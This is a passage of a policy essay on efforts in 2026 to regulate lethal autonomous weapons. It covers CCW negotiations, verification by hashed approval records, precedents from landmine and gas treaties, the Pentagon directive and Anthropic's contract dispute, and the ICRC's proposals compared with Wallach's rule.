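2. A computer turns this file into a *hash*, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed a single pixel. The army sends the hash to an international body and keeps the file secret.
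3. If someone later complains about the attack, the body asks for the file and computes the hash again. If the two strings match, nobody has altered the file since the army sent the hash.

Jamming needn't prevent this, because the approval happens at the control station, not on the drone. If bystanders' phone videos show that the explosion happened after the hash arrived, the army must have recorded its choice of target before the strike.

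The hash can't show that a person made the choice. A program could approve strikes under an officer's name, or an officer could approve every crossroads in the district as a target each morning and let the drones pick among them. Inspectors who read the files might catch the cruder cases, such as six hundred approvals under one name at intervals of 2.5 seconds.

An army could also keep no record of the attacks it wants to hide. Suppose it makes one attack in ten without a human decision and keeps no file on those attacks, and inspectors ask for the files on 20 attacks chosen at random. The chance that all 20 have files is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the inspectors would probably catch the army. If only one attack in a hundred lacks a human decision, the army has an 82 per cent chance of escaping detection. Real inspectors would do worse, because they would hear mainly about attacks that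 left witnesses, and an army can deny that a drone was its own. Such records are therefore better for exposing a general practice than for establishing who was responsible for one death.

For a while, the CCW's draft included a weaker version of this idea. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 text called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in autonomous weapons. Traceability and explainability would help investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who was responsible for it. The final report includes none of the four, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and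 asked campaigners to leave.

They also deleted a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The report still says that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law, but without records it will be very hard to tell whether anyone exercised them.

### What held up earlier bans

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held even though it has no inspectors. It let armies keep laser range-finders and dazzlers, which blind only temporarily, and governments agreed to it before any army depended on the weapons it covers. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers, and many navies already depend on some of them.

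Poison gas is a closer comparison, because armies had used it on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks and never used them against each other on the battlefield. Italy, however, used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Iraq used it extensively against Iran in the 1980s. This record suggests that much of the restraint came from fear of retaliation, although gas was also awkward to use against troops with masks.

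The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well as use and sent inspectors to factories. Inspection removed most of the world's chemical weapons, and by July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But inspection did not stop a government determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018.

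Inspectors could do much less about autonomous weapons, because autonomy is software and there is no stockpile of it to destroy. Fear of retaliation might work better. Cheating is hard to detect because it takes only a few lines of code, but an army whose drones already have the hardware could respond to a rival's violation within weeks by changing its own software. The violator's lead would then be short, unless its first attack was decisive.

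Even under a ban, every army would keep the forbidden software ready. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 left room for this by barring states from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, but letting them retain a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. A minimum is a meaningful limit for mines in a warehouse but means little for software, which an army can copy to 10,000 drones overnight.

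### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines and has more than 160 members. Russia never joined and has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving. Withdrawal takes six months, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The governments attributed their withdrawals to Russian threats, as does ThePrint.

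Ukraine announced in 2025 that it would leave too. The treaty doesn't let a withdrawal take effect while the departing member is fighting a war, so Ukraine declared that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

These departures are strong evidence that a threat can undo a ban, because the governments that left had taken the ban seriously. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and now has to rebuild its stock. Russia was not cheating, since it had never joined the treaty, and everybody knew what it was doing. Better inspections would therefore not have kept Finland in, though Finland might have stayed if Russia had been a member.

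A frightened state does not always leave. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, as did nearly all the members far from Russia. For years, the treaty also kept the five countries from acquiring mines, and they left openly, with notice. A state that wanted to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons would have less to rebuild, so it could be ready to use them on the day its notice ran out.

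### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has never required a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining which levels are appropriate. An officer could arguably exercise enough judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets.

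Its main safeguard is a review. Under both versions, three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and officials at the same level have to approve it again before troops receive it. Several kinds of weapon need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets
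- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects. It also requires systems to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes that users must comply with the laws of war. But the directive does not forbid a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own if the officials approve it, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

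In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the US directive on autonomous weapons, and IANS reports that the Pentagon had not released one by late September. Even a much stricter version would do little to reassure Russia or China, because the American government can rewrite it at any time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One supplier tried to set a firmer limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a contract with the Pentagon that ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in late February. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He didn't claim that such weapons are wrong in themselves.

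In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and that spring two federal courts disagreed about whether to suspend the label while the cases continued.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because elected governments are accountable for how they use weapons, and an army can't easily plan around limits that each supplier sets for itself. But Anthropic wanted stricter limits than American policy required. OpenAI, which quickly signed its own agreement, published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause will restrict less if the revised directive requires less control.

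The practical stakes were smaller than the quarrel suggests. The Washington Post, as cited by IANS, reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Helping people identify targets is different from attacking without them, so this use may have been within Anthropic's limits. Small drones also run specialised programs that don't depend on a chatbot company. The dispute shows that a company can impose consequences on a government that refuses limits, but the Pentagon had another supplier within days.

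### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Progress in the CCW talks is easiest to see in what the parties asked the experts to produce.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Informal meetings to discuss the questions, held in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | A formal group of governmental experts |
| 2021 | "Possible measures", by consensus |
| 2023 | Elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
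| 2026 | An instrument by 2028, with advice on whether it should be binding |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the early meetings, and United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) give the instructions of 2021 and 2023. Thirteen years passed between a request for discussion and a request for an instrument. When states failed to agree on negotiations in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority, including the United States and Russia, for using the consensus rule to hold up the majority.

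The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but it decides by majority, so its votes show where governments stand. In 2024, Stop Killer Robots counted 161 states behind a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against when the full Assembly adopted one that December. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". This time the United States and Israel also voted against.

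On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that the United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to finish them within a year. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon.

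Procedure took up much of the week. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Part of this was a Russian effort, largely unrelated to drones, to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

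On 21 November, the delegates compromised by dropping the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, and she is right that a treaty remains possible. But any of the convention's 128 members can still block one in 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

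### What the main military powers want

Russia opposes new rules most openly. In the United Nations' transcript of the September preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how to control its own. A state could then choose a standard of control that it already meets.

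**The United States** also resists binding limits but wants the talks to continue. At the same meeting it asked for more sessions and for technical subgroups, and it suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal duties. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Americans had looked for a compromise in November while Russia obstructed.

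**China** abstained in October and says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A 2022 Chinese paper listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one with an off switch would be acceptable. Antena 3 counts China among the states open to a new protocol in November, but Russia was sure to object, so China could say so at little risk.

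**Israel** voted against the October resolution and opposed binding rules in November. It may have less to lose than its vote suggests, because its best-known autonomous weapon, the radar-hunting Harpy, would remain lawful under the ICRC's proposals.

The positions of some middle-sized powers are less clear. Antena 3 lists France with Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. But in September the French delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument. He may have meant a non-binding one.

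### The ICRC's ban and Wallach's rule

The ICRC wants to add two provisions to the September elements. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted words come from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The target-profile wording probably also covers software that looks for rifles moving at chest height. The other provision would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and radars.

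Wallach would instead require real-time authorization for any attack that may kill people. The two rules overlap less than their supporters' shared campaign suggests.

| Attack | ICRC's proposal | Wallach's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds and attacks a soldier on foot | Banned | Needs a person's approval at the time |
| A pilot picks out a soldier and software flies the drone to him | Allowed | Allowed |
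| Software finds and attacks a tank with its crew inside | Allowed, within limits | Needs a person's approval at the time |
| Software finds and attacks a bus that is carrying troops | Banned | Needs a person's approval at the time |
| Software shoots down an incoming missile | Allowed | Allowed |

The ICRC gives the example of a bus. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object whoever is inside, a bus may be a lawful target while soldiers are riding in it but becomes an ordinary bus again when they get off. A weapon that recognises buses can't distinguish between these two situations.

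The rules differ most clearly over a tank crew. Wallach cares who decides that people will die, so it makes no difference to him that they are inside a tank. The ICRC argues mainly from likely mistakes. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. This argument doesn't depend on killing by machine being wrong in itself, but it would be weaker if software became good at recognising surrender.

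The ICRC's rule is more likely to survive among rivals because it restricts armies less. Under it, an army could still send drones after tanks and radars when the enemy is jamming its radios, whereas Wallach's rule would require the army to call them off. Commanders facing heavy jamming might abandon Wallach's rule, as submarine crews abandoned their own rules in both world wars. The ICRC's rule would also deprive armies of something useful, since drones in Ukraine hunt soldiers on foot every day.

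It would also be a little easier to check. Investigators who recover a drone's computer may find a list of the objects it has learned to attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Finding "person" on that list would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a drone meant to avoid people also has to recognise them. Under Wallach's rule, the drone's legality depends on whether an officer approved the attack, and its computer may hold no record of that.

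There may be little time left to adopt the ICRC's version. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. If that is still true, armies would be giving up something they don't yet rely on, as they did with blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft included the limit to objects that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by July, and the agreed elements don't include the ban on targeting people either.

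### Would only the scrupulous obey?

The most common objection to any such ban is that it would disarm the wrong side. A government with independent courts and a free press would probably keep its word, or get caught if it didn't, while a government without them could sign the treaty and change the software anyway. In the two-player game between rivals, the government that cheated would gain the advantage of arming alone because its rival had signed and complied.

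The objection is strongest for attacks on moving targets under jamming, where a person's approval is hard to get, and much weaker elsewhere. Both the ICRC and Wallach would let a state that obeys the ban defend its ships against missiles automatically, and that state could use terminal guidance as freely as its enemy. It also gives up less by obeying if it can change its own software soon after a rival is caught breaking the ban.

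Wallach replies that a ban is worth having even if some governments break it, because it would stigmatise the weapons and slow their spread. The history of landmines partly supports him. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. That is hard to explain without the stigma, although the country also fought few wars in which mines would have helped much. In November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, which was losing ground to Russia. The stigma probably restrained a powerful non-member for decades, but no longer did so when an ally was in trouble.

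Some governments evidently expect stigma to matter. India's delegate told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, a request that would be pointless if stigma had no effect. But stigma depends on people knowing who used which weapon. Anyone can photograph a mine left in the ground, and doctors can recognise the symptoms of gas. A drone leaves the same crater whether it or its pilot chose the target, so an army could use autonomous weapons for years without attracting much stigma.

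Stigma also has uneven effects. An American company's employees may resign and its customers may object, while a Russian ministry worries less about either. Wallach's reply is therefore more convincing about slowing the spread of these weapons to smaller countries and armed groups, which mostly buy what others make, than about restraining Russia.

States tired of the consensus rule could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW's draft. A separate treaty could be strict from the start. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. If Russia stayed out of a separate treaty, Finland and Poland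 would have to decide, as they just did with landmines, whether to be bound by a ban that Russia had not joined.

The drafters could instead make the promises conditional. As with the 1925 ban on using gas, members could reserve the right to respond in kind to anyone who uses the weapons first. This would answer much of the complaint that a ban puts scrupulous states at a disadvantage. But members would need to know who used the weapons first, and an army that wanted an excuse could point to almost any unexplained drone strike. Alternatively, the treaty could take effect only once the main producers have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it first, and it has still not entered into force.
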